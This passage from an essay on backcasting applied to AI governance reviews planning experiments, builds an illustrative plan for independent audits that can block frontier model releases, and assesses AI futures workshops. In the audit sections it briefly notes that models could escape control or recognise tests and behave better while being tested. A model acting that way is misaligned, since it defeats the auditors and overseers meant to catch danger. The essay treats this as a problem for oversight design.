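| Write an imagined 12-page paper in two weeks | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Finish a real project due within a month | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Finish a real project due within two weeks | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners were less optimistic in every experiment. In the last one, the researchers asked people two weeks later when they had finished. On average, backward planners had finished 0.18 days later than they predicted, forward planners 1.93 days later, and people with no set direction 1.21 days later. Backward planners predicted their finish times more accurately than the others but did not finish significantly sooner.

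These averages cover only the 125 people who had finished their projects. Another 36 said they hadn't finished, though every project was supposed to be due by then. The worst overruns were probably among those 36, so all three groups may have been more optimistic than they appear from these averages.

This partly answers DPMC's warning about optimism, at least for small projects. But the result may arise simply because a backward planner starts by thinking about the deadline, and people's estimates tend to stay close to whatever number they start from. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because backward planners also reported new insights, expected more obstacles and listed more steps.

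The evidence about the number of steps people list matters most for backcasting, but it is limited. In the experiment about an imagined date, backward planners listed 12.9 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for forward planners and 11.4 for people who weren't assigned a direction. The other three experiments showed no clear increase. Backward planners expected more difficulty with the two imagined tasks but not with the real projects.

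Wiese and colleagues' pooled analysis shows a small increase in steps across all four experiments. However, its figures for the last experiment are almost identical to those for the first on all six measures and do not match the last experiment's own results. Somebody probably copied a column by mistake. Using the last experiment's own averages reduces the pooled increase from 0.21 to about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The mistake hardly affects the finding about completion times.

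### Motivation, and a narrower view

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) studied motivation in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*. Their five studies involved about 300 students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. Iasevoli (2018) describes two of them in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam, and those who arranged them backward intended to work harder. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same for an imagined job interview, with a similar result.

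Planning backward sometimes affected performance as well as intentions. Students who planned backward for a final exam scored better than those who planned forward, although Ünlü notes that the two groups had wanted similar grades. The benefit appeared only for complicated goals. For a midterm, which needed a simpler plan, backward planners were no more motivated than forward planners and felt more pressed for time.

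In Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference*, Park explains that forward planners keep coming across alternative routes and lose sight of the essential steps. Someone who starts from the last step can see more clearly what must come just before it. Working backward may help a student with a fixed exam date and a known list of chapters, but it could be a drawback for a government, because the alternative routes it leaves out may include a better policy.

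Researchers also disagree about how working backward affects people's awareness of obstacles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests that backward planners assume success, while forward planners have to think about what could prevent it. Wiese and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their imagined tasks. Facilitators should therefore ask about obstacles directly rather than rely on the direction of planning to reveal them.

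Later tests gave mixed results. Ünlü asked 104 people to put 19 tasks for organising a company event in order. Backward planners rated the job harder than forward planners did (4.8 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale) and did not find their plans any clearer. When the event was six months away, backward planners were more confident of success and felt less time pressure.

*Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019) tested an exercise that looks more like a backcast. Students described an ideal future self, then planned how to become that person. Across three studies, planning backward had some effect on motivation when the ideal was close in time, but not when it was distant. Boulton advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

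### From an essay to a society

In several of these experiments, the researchers supplied the steps. A student given 15 study activities can put them in a better order but cannot discover new ones. These experiments therefore show how planning direction affects confidence and effort, but not whether people who plan backward find steps that others miss.

Students also know what writing an essay involves, control nearly all of the work and find out within weeks whether the plan worked. A country that wants to regulate AI has done nothing quite like it before. Its plan depends on legislators, companies and courts with their own aims, and the people who wrote it may have retired before anyone can judge it. Wiese and colleagues say nobody knows whether backward planning works for groups. They expect it to help more with distant projects, because people simplify those more, but Boulton's results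 on motivation give this little support.

Research on prediction is a better guide to when working backward should help. *Why people predict backward or forward* gives the example of a paper maze with many dead ends and one route to the exit. Tracing the route back from the exit avoids the dead ends that someone starting at the entrance keeps hitting. In six experiments with 1,299 people, *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024) found that people predicted backward when possible futures outnumbered possible presents, and forward when many starting points led to few outcomes.

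By this reasoning, a backcast is most useful for a narrow goal that few routes reach. A goal that names an institution and its powers is a much better candidate than "AI makes most people better off," which many combinations of policy and luck could bring about. Even then, a backcaster has to guess where the obstacles are, while someone solving a printed maze can see the walls.

### A worked example: audits that can stop a release

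The backcast below is illustrative. Its end state is that by the start of 2036, no frontier model is deployed without an audit by a body that is independent of its developer and can stop the release. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

The wording already needs to be more specific. A worldwide plan would require an agreement between rival governments, so the example covers only models deployed in the United States. "Deployed" is also ambiguous, because a developer may use a new model for its own research and programming for months before selling it. If the model could escape control or help build a more dangerous one, an audit on the day of sale would be too late. The example therefore counts substantial use inside the company as deployment.

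Suppose it is 2036 and the audit body refuses to let a developer release a model. What must already exist for that refusal to be justified and to stay in force?

1. **Law.** A developer could abandon a voluntary promise on the day it became expensive. The body therefore needs legal power to block a release, and the developer needs a way to appeal.
2. **A measurable threshold.** Developers have to know in advance which models the law covers, and a court has to be able to check.
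3. **Valid tests.** An appeal court would ask why failing the audit means that a model is dangerous. Auditors need evidence that test results predict what models do after release.
4. **Access.** Auditors can't run those tests properly through the public version of a product. They may need the model without its safety filters, records of its training and interviews with the people who built it.
5. **Staff.** Somebody has to understand all this material, and be free to give an unwelcome answer.
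6. **Independent funding.** If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be agreeable. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The following year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

For each item, a planner should then ask whether the end state could exist without it. Some binding rule seems necessary, for instance, because even if insurers refused to cover unaudited models, a rich developer could go without insurance. The threshold could depend on what a model can do in a short preliminary test instead of on a number of computing operations. Money could come from a compulsory levy on developers or from general taxation.

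### The latest start date

Suppose that valid tests take two years to develop, the institution takes three years to build, and the law takes two years to pass and come into force. Suppose also that each has to wait for the one before. The institution can't train auditors until it has tests worth teaching, and Congress won't give it power over releases until it has done competent work without that power. The subtraction then runs as follows:

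- The law must be in force at the start of 2036, so work on it starts by 2034.
- The institution must be working by 2034, so building it starts by 2031.
- The tests must be ready by 2031, so work on them starts by 2029.

The whole plan takes seven years, so it must start by the beginning of 2029. The threshold is part of the law, and staff and funding are part of the institution. If models that need such audits arrive before 2036, the latest start date becomes earlier by the same amount.

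The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Years needed | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, as above | 7 | 2029 |
| Congress works on the law while the institution is being built | 5 | 2031 |
| One after another, and each takes a year longer | 10 | 2026 |
| One after another, and each takes half as long again | 10.5 | Mid-2025 |

Allowing for modest overruns, the plan is already late. That is a good reason to look for work that can happen at the same time, but it doesn't justify treating 2029 as a safe date.

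Some of the work has begun. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people a year before the latest start date. But annual company audits don't ensure that every new model is audited before release. A developer could pass an audit in January and put a much more capable model into use in March.

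### A loop and two conflicts

The chain contains a circular dependency that is easy to miss in the list. Auditors need access to unreleased models to develop valid tests from 2029 to 2031, but the law that would compel developers to give access doesn't arrive until 2036, and in this plan it depends on those tests. Planners have to break the loop, either with an early law that covers only access or with voluntary agreements.

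Voluntary agreements can achieve some transparency, as when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

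Access and secrecy conflict here. Publishing the redacted material could make the race more dangerous if it shows how to speed up AI research. But readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgement, and a company could use the same argument to hide something embarrassing. An official audit body could reduce the problem by letting inspectors see everything and publish only their decision, while a judge could examine the evidence in private. The body would then hold the secrets of every leading developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

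Independence also conflicts with expertise. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to work there later. If auditors could have no such ties, the body would have fewer people who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong. Requiring auditors to sell their shares and wait two years before returning to industry is a reasonable compromise, but salaries would have to be high enough for good people to accept those terms. The funding in item 6 must therefore be much larger than a planner who considered only office space and computers would have budgeted.

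Someone planning forward from the Illinois law would probably also have noticed the shortage of auditors, since the law creates demand for them by 2028. They might have been slower to ask about the power to stop a release, because an annual audit gives them no reason to. Planners can find the loop between tests and access only by writing down what depends on what, which they can do working forward or backward.

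### Why a convincing chain can still fail

Each of the six preconditions sounds achievable. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of being in place on time, and meeting one doesn't change the odds of meeting the others. The chance of getting all six is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. For an 80 percent chance overall, each would need a chance of about 96 percent.

Detail makes a story more believable, so people tend to miss that each added step is another thing that can go wrong. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Forecasters who judged the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations gave a higher probability than those who judged a break for any reason. It can't be higher, because a break that accompanies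 an invasion is still a break. A backcast can mislead in the same way, because each added step helps explain how the end state comes about.

Planners can make each step more likely to succeed by preparing a second route for it. If each route works 80 percent of the time and the two fail independently, the step succeeds 96 percent of the time.

| Routes for each step | Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
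|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 26% |
| Two, where the backup works half the time when the main route has failed | 90% | 53% |
| Two that are fully independent | 96% | 78% |

In practice, backups are seldom fully independent. If a levy on developers fails because Congress opposes regulating AI, general taxation will probably fail for the same reason, since Congress would have to approve that too. A foundation's endowment is a better backup because it doesn't need a vote in Congress. Some steps, such as securing the power to block a release, have few alternatives.

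The steps aren't independent either, which can help. A serious AI accident might lead legislators to pass the law, developers to open their records and good engineers to apply for jobs as auditors, all in the same year. If each step has an 80 percent chance but they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of getting all six is higher than the 26 percent found by multiplying the six chances, though it can't exceed 80 percent. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it is useful for getting a group to ask which step is weakest and what they would do if it failed.

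### What the chain leaves out

A backcast contains only steps that its participants have thought of. Ten years ago, a group planning AI audits would probably have listed laws, standards and inspectors, but few people would have added a way to test models that can detect when they are being tested. Auditors now need one, because such a model may behave better during a test than in use. Working backward could not have revealed that step to people who didn't foresee the problem.

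A backward chain of steps also leaves out how other people will respond. If the threshold is a number of computing operations, a developer can train a model just below it. The developer can also release a model abroad first and leave American customers to get access on their own, or offer the best auditors jobs at twice their salary. These responses are all lawful and easy to foresee from the developer's point of view, but a planner who asks only what must come before the end state has no reason to consider it.

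Working backward misses side effects for a similar reason. The audit body needs to stop dangerous models, so the chain includes the power to do so. The chain doesn't prompt anyone to ask what else the body might do with that power, such as delaying a company that has criticised the government. It also doesn't show that a certificate might make hospitals and banks less careful because they assume the auditors have checked everything. To find these problems, a group has to start from each step and ask what it would cause.

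### Checking the plan forward

Assumption-based planning is a good way to find and manage the assumptions a plan depends on. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Planners look for an existing plan's load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly. They pick out the ones that plausible events could break before the plan is complete. For each of these, they choose a signpost that would warn them it is failing, a shaping action to keep it true, and a hedging action to prepare for its failure.

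For the audit plan, the result might look like this.

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power identifies the dangerous models | Developers learn to do more with less computing | A model below the threshold matches one above it | Let the audit body adjust the threshold | Also cover any model that shows certain dangerous abilities |
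| State audits continue until a federal law replaces them | Congress overrides state laws | Such a clause advances in a federal bill | Press for audits in the federal bill | Require audits in government purchasing contracts |
| Developers keep giving outsiders access | A leak, or fiercer competition | Agreements lapse or redactions grow | Build secure rooms where auditors can work without removing data | Improve tests that need only a customer's access |
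| Enough auditors stay independent | Developers hire them away | More auditors leave than join | Raise pay and fund training | Arrange to borrow staff from other countries' institutes |

The hedging actions supply some of the second routes in the calculation above, and planners can use the signposts to decide when to start using them. The method still depends on somebody noticing the assumption, so it helps to include people who dislike the plan, such as a developer's lawyer, who can easily think of ways around it.

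A premortem is quicker. The group imagines that it is 2036, that the audit body exists, and that it has just approved a model that caused a disaster. Each person writes down what happened. Mitchell and colleagues found that people give more specific explanations when they treat an outcome as certain. A premortem treats failure as certain, so it also counters the confidence that comes from explaining success all day.

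Planners can check their guesses about how long each step will take against how long similar projects took. Wiese and colleagues mention evidence that this reduces delays and overspending on large construction projects, but add that planners can seldom find a set of comparable cases. The audit plan has a few rough comparisons. Congress created a new regulator for company auditors in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and many of its duties applied only later. Two years for the law is therefore plausible, but it may take longer, and planners would benefit from having a draft ready, as supporters of renewable power did in Germany.

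Planners can also use history to see how easily a familiar institution might not have existed. Bendor and colleagues cite MacKay and McKiernan's suggestion that imagining how past events could have gone differently helps expose hidden biases in scenarios. A group could ask what would have happened to American company audits if Enron had survived another five years. If its members conclude that the regulator would probably not exist, they should reconsider how much of the 80 percent they gave to the law depends on a disaster they are trying to prevent.

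## What have backcasting exercises about AI produced?

Few groups have published a backcast about AI as a whole. In *Entangled AI*, Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) searched the top-ranked journals for projects that started from a desired future for AI in general. They found none, though a few projects included AI as one factor among several. The exercises that have appeared since contain detailed visions and some well-described conflicts, but much less about who should do what and by when.

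### Explaining a future that somebody else chose

On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, an organisation that applies history to present decisions, held a one-day workshop in Washington. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pilot for combining backcasting with history. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. The organisers divided them into two groups and gave each a description of a flourishing world in 2045.

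- **Rising Choir:** An open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them decide everything from where to put drinking fountains to what goes into treaties. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy is twenty times larger.
- **The Singularis:** People with AI enhancements live in harmony with people who have none. Everyone receives a basic income and works about ten hours a week on community projects.

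Participants worked in groups and imagined they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI, to everyone's surprise, had turned out well. They had to explain which key actions people took between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed someone from each group as if they were the book's author.

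The Rising Choir group spent much of that hour disputing the scenario. Participants compared V.O.I.C.E. with TikTok, which also shapes opinion at huge scale but is run by a single company. They doubted that the tool would give enough weight to experts, or that countries with different rules on data and free speech would share one platform. They also questioned the growth figure, with good reason, since an economy that grows twentyfold in twenty years has to grow by about 16 percent a year, roughly five times the world's usual rate. Participants added that China, South Korea and Western Europe expect their populations to shrink, so robots would also have to make up for missing workers.

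The Singularis group also had objections, for instance that some people enjoy work or the status it brings and might not want a ten-hour week. But this group did sketch a route, in which patients with chronic diseases or disabilities ask for AI devices as treatment and regulators approve them. Later devices do more than restore normal health, and eventually some people have abilities that no unaided human has. Participants also asked questions about this route that the scenario had skipped, including where treatment ends and enhancement begins, who decides which people get enhancements, and what to do about a device that would make someone a better criminal.

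This route was probably easier to find because it starts with something patients already want and a regulator that already approves medical devices, whereas Rising Choir requires a new tool, new institutions and the cooperation of most of the world. Neither group had chosen the future it worked on. Lempert and colleagues contrast the workshop with an earlier RAND study on ending traffic deaths in the United States, whose participants were already committed to that goal. They admit that suitable scenarios were hard to find because the AI workshop's participants had no shared idea of what flourishing would mean.

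A facilitator could still have used the morning's objections to start a backcast by rewriting each one as a question about a precondition. For example, "One company runs TikTok" could become "Who would pay for a platform that no company owns?"

### Did the history help?

Over lunch, the Long Run Institute presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied new technologies such as electricity, and monopolies. The groups then revised their pathways.

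The Rising Choir group stopped arguing about V.O.I.C.E. and discussed how twentieth-century institutions might have to change. Participants cited Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared resources without state direction. They thought a political or economic shock might cause a backlash and push people toward decentralised organisation, and noted that the result could be quite unpleasant, even if the scenario described it favourably.

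The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment. Participants argued over whether regulation or unions had stopped innovation on the railways. They worried that large AI companies were using warnings about catastrophe to obtain licensing rules that suited them, and that governments had few sources of technical advice outside those companies. They said universities could not afford even to reproduce the results of commercial laboratories.

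Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped participants take a broader view. The cases clearly influenced what participants discussed, since monopolies and research funding came up repeatedly in the afternoon. It is less clear whether they improved the backcast. By then participants had already spent an hour on the problem, answered a journalist's questions and heard from the other group, any of which might have led to a better second discussion. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect, but they suggest surveying participants before and after, and running some workshops without the history for comparison.

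Both groups also moved away from 2045 in the afternoon. In the final session, participants called for new approaches to monopoly, more international cooperation, and AI governance that balances innovation with the public good. These aims are reasonable, but a meeting on AI policy could have reached them without a scenario. The organisers had asked for actions between 2025 and 2030, but their account contains no dated steps.

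Their own lessons mostly concern the starting point. They would let participants create the scenarios, even if that took a second day, and would support the scenarios with more detail and data. They would also invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens. Letting participants create the scenarios would address the morning's main problem, because people are more willing to explain how a future came about if they wanted it.

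### Preconditions without causes

Participants in the Hungarian study created their own vision of the future. Köves and colleagues held two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022 with people who worked on AI or related subjects in business, universities, civil society and the media. In the project's separate report, *Artifical intelligence serving the future*, Köves, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) write that the aim was to find out what experts would like AI to be in 2060 and which steps they considered important for getting there.

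On the first day, participants wrote short headlines from an ideal future, changing groups as they went. The researchers combined these into a single text, which participants revised before they met again. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and then worked out steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers allowed six hours for the vision and four for the steps. To help participants work backward from the goals, they adapted the futures wheel, a diagram normally used to think forward from an event to its consequences.

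In the resulting vision, AI serves individual well-being, social justice and the natural world together. People live in self-organised communities and can choose not to use AI. They govern themselves by "liquid democracy", in which each person either votes on an issue or passes the vote to someone they trust. The researchers named the vision "entangled AI", after quantum entanglement, although no participant had used the phrase.

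After the workshops, the researchers drew a systems map, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence which others, based on what participants had argued. Ten factors lead directly to individual well-being, which participants treated as the purpose of the whole system. At the other end are factors that influence others but have no arrows leading to them. Köves and colleagues call these preconditions:

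- People respect the limits of what the Earth can regenerate.
- They use complex technology for some problems, and basic equipment or no technology for others.
- Humans continue to oversee how AI develops and make the ethical choices explicitly.
- The knowledge behind AI is open to everyone.
- People can influence collective decisions.
- Society rewards useful activities, including ones that nobody now counts as paid work.

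The map shows no causes for factors that have no incoming arrows. A pathway would have to start with those causes, so a backcaster would next ask what could lead people to respect the Earth's limits, or who would pay for useful work that is currently unpaid.

The steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025 might fill some of these gaps, but the journal article does not list them and refers readers to the project report for the detailed results. The omission is unfortunate because 2025 has passed, and anyone with the list could check how many of that year's steps happened. The article's policy recommendations are for researchers to mix technological and social concepts, planners to use backcasting, and policymakers to regularly consult experts' visions. None of these is a step toward the 2060 that participants described.

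Two of the preconditions, openness and human oversight, also conflict. Corvinus University of Budapest's *There is a chance to a perfect future* (2024) quotes Köves as saying that the ideal future depends on people not giving up the control and regulation of AI. Participants expected expert communities to provide some of this oversight. But if the knowledge behind AI is open and anyone can develop it further, experts cannot control what everyone does with it. The article presents openness and oversight as parts of one system and does not discuss which should take priority.

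Köves and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the participants' discussion and attribute them to lack of time. Nobody mentioned China's social credit system. Participants touched on bias, inequality and cultural differences but did not examine them, and they barely discussed human augmentation or virtual environments. Nobody brought up European Union regulation, although all the participants were European. This is the most surprising omission, because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act more than a year earlier and Hungary would have to apply it. A plan for Hungary that ignores EU law leaves out both an obstacle and one of the country's best ways of influencing AI companies.

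The researchers see it as an advantage that backcasting kept the group from producing pessimistic results. This probably helped participants describe what they wanted. But a plan that relies on human oversight also needs to cover how people might lose that oversight, and a day spent on ideal futures gives participants little reason to think about it.

### Details that readers can dispute

The Rising Choir scenario came from a competition run by Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute. In 2025 the programme published AI Pathways, a pair of much longer scenarios. In one, tool AI delivers many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence. The other describes "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise technologies that protect people.

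According to the Foresight Institute, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, drafted both reports, and revised them in response to the experts' comments. Each report had thirteen contributors, including Anthony Aguirre for the tool AI report and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for the d/acc report. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* gives the scenarios a horizon of 2035 and presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

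In the d/acc scenario, communities run solar and battery systems that earn money from the electricity grid and supply power when it fails. One reader replied that batteries are still far too expensive for storing several days' electricity, and suggested compressed air or pumped water for larger systems. The same reader thought that local farms in containers would waste energy if they relied on artificial light. Nobody could object so specifically to "people respect the limits of what the Earth can regenerate". Adding detail makes a vision more likely to be wrong, but it also helps people with relevant knowledge identify the errors.

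The comments also showed that the tool AI scenario was ambiguous about whether tool AI was the end state or a stage on the way to one. According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. This surprised the reader, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project answered that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage that would leave society free to build more general AI once it was better prepared. If tool AI is a stage, a backcaster also has to work out who decides when it ends and what they would need to see first.

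To test the scenarios, the Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about important milestones in each future, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Forecasts like these can work as the signposts of assumption-based planning. If forecasters give a milestone a 10 percent chance, its supporters know where they need to do more or find another route. But the forecasts can't show whether the milestone is necessary, since the future might arrive without it.

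### Conflicts appear when people choose actions

A workshop on openness in AI produced the clearest set of conflicts. Seventy-five people registered, more than half from universities and most of the rest from civil society, industry and government. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that groups of seven to nine first imagined the world they wanted in ten years, then proposed actions, and finally listed research questions. The organisers say they used backcasting to work out which kinds of openness, governance and design could make the desired futures possible.

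The groups largely agreed that they wanted a future with shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and environmental sustainability. They proposed many actions, such as public computing facilities, stable funding for people who maintain open software, and rules requiring openness in the systems governments buy. Comparing these actions revealed four disagreements.

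| Disagreement | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| What is openness for? | It is good in itself, so the law should protect developers who release models | It is a means to other goals, so developers should answer for foreseeable harm |
| What should people work on? | Releasing more models and data | Helping more people use what already exists |
| Should openness be compulsory? | Yes, for everyone | Not where it would endanger vulnerable groups |
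| Is openness enough? | Yes, shared control will grow out of it | No, it depends on who builds and governs the systems |

One group included both sides of the third disagreement in its list, saying that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. Smith and colleagues seldom saw participants argue openly about the conflicts, and found most of them afterwards by looking for proposals that could not easily coexist. The disagreements were clearest in the session on actions. This is decent evidence that moving from a vision to steps can reveal conflicts that the vision hides, although a group that had listed actions without a vision might have found the same ones.

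The organisers did not seek consensus because they thought it would suppress minority views. This helped bring out the conflicts but left them unresolved, and a pathway has to resolve at least some of them. Some may be easier to resolve than they look. For example, a legislature could protect developers who test and document an open model before release, and hold liable those who ignore a foreseeable danger. The dispute over compulsory openness is harder to resolve because someone has to decide which dangers justify an exception.

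*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a European workshop on computer chips, held in early 2025, whose design could help show whether starting from a desired future makes a difference. Over two five-hour days, experts first identified the semiconductor industry's problems and recommended ways to address them, then developed ideal futures and proposed measures for reaching them. Because the same people made both lists, any measure that appeared only on the second might be one they found by starting from the future. They may also simply have thought of more on the second day, but another workshop could test for this by reversing the order for half its participants.

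### Which exercises really work backward?

The Hungarian study is the clearest case of backcasting. Participants fixed the end state first and then worked backward, setting steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. Participants in the RAND workshop also began with an end state and treated success as certain, but they then answered questions that moved forward from the actions of 2025–2030 to what followed. The openness and semiconductor workshops went from a desired future to a list of measures, without a chain of steps connecting the two.

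AI Pathways is better described as a pair of desirable scenarios than as a backcasting exercise. It covers timelines, enabling conditions and what it would take to reach each future, but its main purpose is to make the two futures concrete enough to discuss. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents them as alternatives to a race toward artificial general intelligence and considers how people might combine them.

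Others use the word "backcasting" more loosely. Lee (2025), in *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions*, describes a workshop at Georgetown University in which participants imagined society following four courses to 2049: growth, collapse, continuation and transformation. They considered how AI might affect each course, wrote policies such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements, and marked when each policy would have to take effect. Lee calls part of this backcasting, but the participants mostly worked forward from today's technology to its effects. A backcast could still start from collapse, since Robinson allowed unwanted futures as starting points.

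The Brussels research institute CEPS (2025) brought together 21 experts to consider alternative scenarios for AI. It gives backcasting the narrower role of finding the choices that would make a preferred future more likely than the others. Published three horizons exercises on AI seem even rarer. One writer sketched the newsletter's map of software work without a workshop.

### Dates, actors, conflicts and decision points

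| Exercise | Dated steps | Named actors | Conflicts found | Decision points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Long Run Institute | None reported | General types, such as regulators and large technology companies | Treatment or enhancement; innovation or regulation | Nearly: who may approve an enhancement |
| Hungarian study | Set for 2050, 2040 and 2025, but not listed in the article | Mostly people, communities and experts | Few, though participants noted that AI itself uses energy and materials | None identified as such |
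| AI Pathways | Timelines to 2035 | Some institutions, such as national investment funds | Safety or speed; protection for rich communities but not poor ones | Milestones, which may or may not be choices |
| Openness workshop | None | General types, such as developers and government buyers | Four, described in detail | Implied: whether to make openness compulsory |
| Georgetown workshop | Participants marked when policies must take effect | Policymakers | None described | Nearly: the dates for each policy |

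These exercises were best at revealing conflicts. Even in the Hungarian vision, which looks harmonious, comparing the preconditions shows a conflict between openness and oversight.

Dates such as 2040 or 2050 show only roughly which steps should happen first. They are not latest start dates, because nobody appears to have estimated how long each step takes. Participants in the Georgetown workshop came closer by asking when a policy had to be in force. Subtracting the time a legislature needs to pass it would have given them a latest start date.

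Most of the actors are too general to be given a task. "Regulators" could mean a medical agency, a competition authority or a national AI office, and each could reasonably assume that another was responsible. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is much more specific. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent making AI safe and spreading its power widely. The plan is a recommended course of events told as a story. Readers may think the agreement unlikely, but they know which governments would have to sign it and can ask what would persuade each one.

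Decision points are the rarest result of these exercises. The Singularis group came close to identifying one when it asked who would decide which enhancements to allow. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would probably face that question first, when a company applied to sell a device that gave patients better than normal memory or sight. If the agency approved it as an ordinary treatment, other companies would expect the same. The group could have recorded that application as a decision point and asked what rules the agency would need to have in place beforehand.

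The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios to identify important decisions for policymakers, without starting from a desired future. In one scenario AI stops improving, and in another companies gain much more power. Such decisions are easier to find by comparing several futures than by working back from one, because a planner can look for the moment at which the futures diverge. AI Pathways has two end states, so a planner could look for the earliest choice that favours one and makes the other harder to reach. Letting anyone download the most capable models might be such a choice, since it would suit d/acc but make it much harder to keep AI to limited tools.

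## Who chooses the desired future?

Participants in the RAND workshop spent much of their morning disputing a future that the organisers had given them. In the early backcasting studies, analysts chose the desired future. By 2003 John Robinson, who had named backcasting two decades earlier, had come to think that analysts should not choose it at all. In what he calls second-order backcasting, participants start with broad goals, try out some choices, look at the likely consequences, and revise the choices until they reach a future they want, which may be one that nobody had in mind at the start. They discuss how to get there only afterwards.

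Robinson demonstrated this to a Dutch audience in 2010 with software for planning a growing city. The audience ranked quiet neighbourhoods second among five priorities, then voted to house new residents in existing built-up areas. The software showed that this would make the city noisier but lower the cost of living, because dense areas need less infrastructure per person. People seldom expect that link, and a group that had fixed its vision beforehand would have had no chance to discover it.

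Robinson gives three reasons for letting participants choose the desired future. The first is legitimacy, because people have a right to a say in futures that will affect them. The second is knowledge, because residents know things about their town that analysts don't, and experts have no special authority on which trade-offs are acceptable. The third is commitment, because people tend to resist plans that an elite imposes on them.

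The argument that participation builds commitment is the weakest of the three. In Quist's Dutch cases, the project in which participants had the most influence over the content had almost no follow-up. The argument that participation makes a plan legitimate would hold even if participation never improved a plan.

### Can participants choose the wrong future?

Robinson's team tried the approach in the Georgia Basin, the region around Vancouver, between 1999 and 2004. *Sustainability as a Problem of Design* (Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, 2006) reports that some team members worried that participants would choose a future that wasn't sustainable. The team decided to let participants judge for themselves. This did not settle the argument, partly because the structure of the software, QUEST, strongly influenced what participants thought.

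QUEST could show how a choice would affect the economy or the environment, but it was much weaker on poverty, equity and crime, because researchers know too little about their causes to model them. A group planning for AI would face a worse version of this problem, because no model can project power, work and dignity forty years ahead.

It is sensible for experts to explain what would follow from a choice and for participants to decide whether they want that outcome. But this works only if the experts roughly agree. AI researchers disagree about whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves, so an organiser can influence the chosen future by deciding which researcher briefs the participants. It's fairer to invite researchers who disagree, although participants then have to judge a technical dispute that the researchers haven't resolved.

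Most participants would commit only half a day, which was rarely enough for a group to develop more than one scenario and revise it once or twice. The approach depends on people changing their minds after they see a scenario's consequences, so many groups probably stopped too early.

Some organisers did not want an open choice. Officials in one municipality wanted neither the public nor other officials in the workshops, and Robinson and colleagues say that their local partners' goals ranged from learning together to manipulation. *Envisioning futures of African agriculture* argues more broadly that the futures exercises run by development organisations can hide unequal power and so entrench it. A donor can choose the question, the participants and the facilitator, and still describe the result as the community's vision.

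### From citizens' visions to policy advice

The CIVISTI method (Citizens' Visions on Science, Technology and Innovation) deals with the expert problem by keeping experts out of the room while citizens imagine the future. Sotoudeh and Gudowsky (2018), in *Participatory foresight for technology assessment*, list four projects that used it between 2008 and 2017. About 560 citizens produced 190 visions, and about 610 experts and stakeholders worked on them. The method has three steps:

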